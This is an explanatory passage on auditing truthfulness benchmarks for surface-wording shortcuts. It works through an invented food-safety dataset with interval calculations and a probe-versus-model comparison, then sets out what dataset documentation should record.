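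The dataset and results in this example are invented. The dataset contains 1,000 questions about food safety, each with one true and one false answer. The team that made it wants to use it to test language models and train a truth probe.

The shortcut score is the percentage of pairs in which a classifier using only surface features scores the true answer higher than the false one, so chance is 50%. Before the audit, the team sets two limits. The dataset may be used for training only if the upper end of the score's 95% interval is at most 55%, and for testing only if the classifier scores the false answer higher in at least 300 pairs.

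The audit uses five-fold cross-validation and keeps the two answers to each question together. The classifier picks the true answer in 620 pairs. An approximate 95% interval for a share p of n pairs is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.62 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 59.0% to 65.0%. Its lower end is above the 55% limit, so the dataset fails as training data. The wording points to the wrong answer in the other 380 pairs, which are enough for testing.

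The team then tests a language model on the questions without giving it any examples from the dataset. To see what failing the training limit means in practice, the team also trains a probe on the labels and scores it with the same five folds. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method gets right, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | All 1,000 pairs | 620 pairs where wording points to the true answer | 380 pairs where wording points to the false answer |
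|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features only | 62.0 (59.0–65.0) | 100 | 0 |
| Language model, no examples | 86.2 (84.1–88.3) | 90.0 (87.6–92.4) | 80.0 (76.0–84.0) |
| Probe trained on the labels | 85.5 (83.3–87.7) | 98.1 (97.0–99.1) | 65.0 (60.2–69.8) |

The first row reaches 100% and 0% because the surface classifier's predictions define the two groups. The other two methods have almost the same overall score but very different scores on the pairs where the wording misleads.

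The language model's 10-point gap between the groups could mean that it relies slightly on the cue, or that the 380 pairs are harder. The probe's gap on the same pairs is 33 points. Difficulty might affect the two methods differently, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The probe has probably learned the cue along with something more useful, since it still beats chance on the misleading pairs.

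To confirm this, the team uses 400 pairs on the same subject from other writers, who took care to make denials wrong as often as right. The surface classifier, trained on the first dataset, gets 204 right, or 51.0% (46.1–55.9). The language model gets 332 right, or 83.0% (79.3–86.7), and chance could explain the difference from its earlier 86.2%. The probe gets only 268 right, or 67.0% (62.4–71.6), down from 85.5%.

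The dataset can serve as a test for methods that haven't used its labels, as long as the team reports the 380 misleading pairs separately. It shouldn't serve as training data in its present form. The team also shouldn't rank the probe's 85.5% against the language model's 86.2%, because the probe had access to labels from the same source.

Suppose the team prunes the dataset to 700 pairs and the shortcut score falls to 52.0%. The interval is then 48.3% to 55.7%. The score is no longer distinguishable from chance, but the dataset still narrowly fails the training limit. With the same score, it would need about 1,070 pairs to lower the upper end of the interval to 55%. The team can write more pairs or look for a better repair, but it shouldn't raise the limit after seeing the result. It should also audit the repaired dataset with new folds, and preferably with features that weren't used in the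 pruning.

### What the documentation should record

Other people can follow these decisions only if the dataset's documentation explains them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which compares several formats for reporting AI evaluations, finds that benchmarks themselves are still underdocumented. A draft NIST standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), lists the fields that documentation of models and datasets should or could include, according to NIST. NIST released the draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September.

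The most important entry for wording shortcuts is the intended use, including uses the makers advise against. Namjoo and colleagues recommend their 476-pair dataset for evaluation, alongside other truthfulness tests. They also say that their audit covers only certain English wording cues, and that models that memorised TruthfulQA's items will have an advantage on the cleaned version too.

The documentation should also identify who or what wrote each part of an item, include the exact instructions and worked examples, and state whether the true and false answers came from different sources. Reused data needs the same documentation, since Bean and colleagues found that about four in ten benchmarks take items from existing ones.

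Label quality belongs there as well. Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher choose between a true and a false answer for 100 TruthfulQA questions. The researcher disagreed with the benchmark on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. Correct answers can also change over time. The two researchers who analysed the multiple-choice version found that 19 of their 256 questions were unclear about the period they covered, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Anyone who builds a truth-labelling benchmark should therefore record the date they checked each answer.

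For each audit, the record should give the features, the classifier, the score with its interval, and how related items were grouped. Brown and colleagues' fast stress test scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench with random folds but 38.8 when all questions about a scene stayed in the same fold, so a score is hard to interpret without the grouping. The record should also include audits that found nothing, because they show which cues the makers looked for.

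A repaired dataset needs a new version number and a description of what changed. Filtering VSI-Bench removed 85.7% of its medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the filtered set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement. Repairs can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write additional answer options that would make the questions harder, but Balepur and colleagues report that some of these options are implausible and others are also correct.

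Finally, users need to know how exposed the test items are. The makers can record when the items and answers became public, and whether they have kept some back for later checks. Bean and colleagues also suggest including a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep the benchmark out of their training data. This works only if developers filter for the string and other websites don't copy the questions without it.
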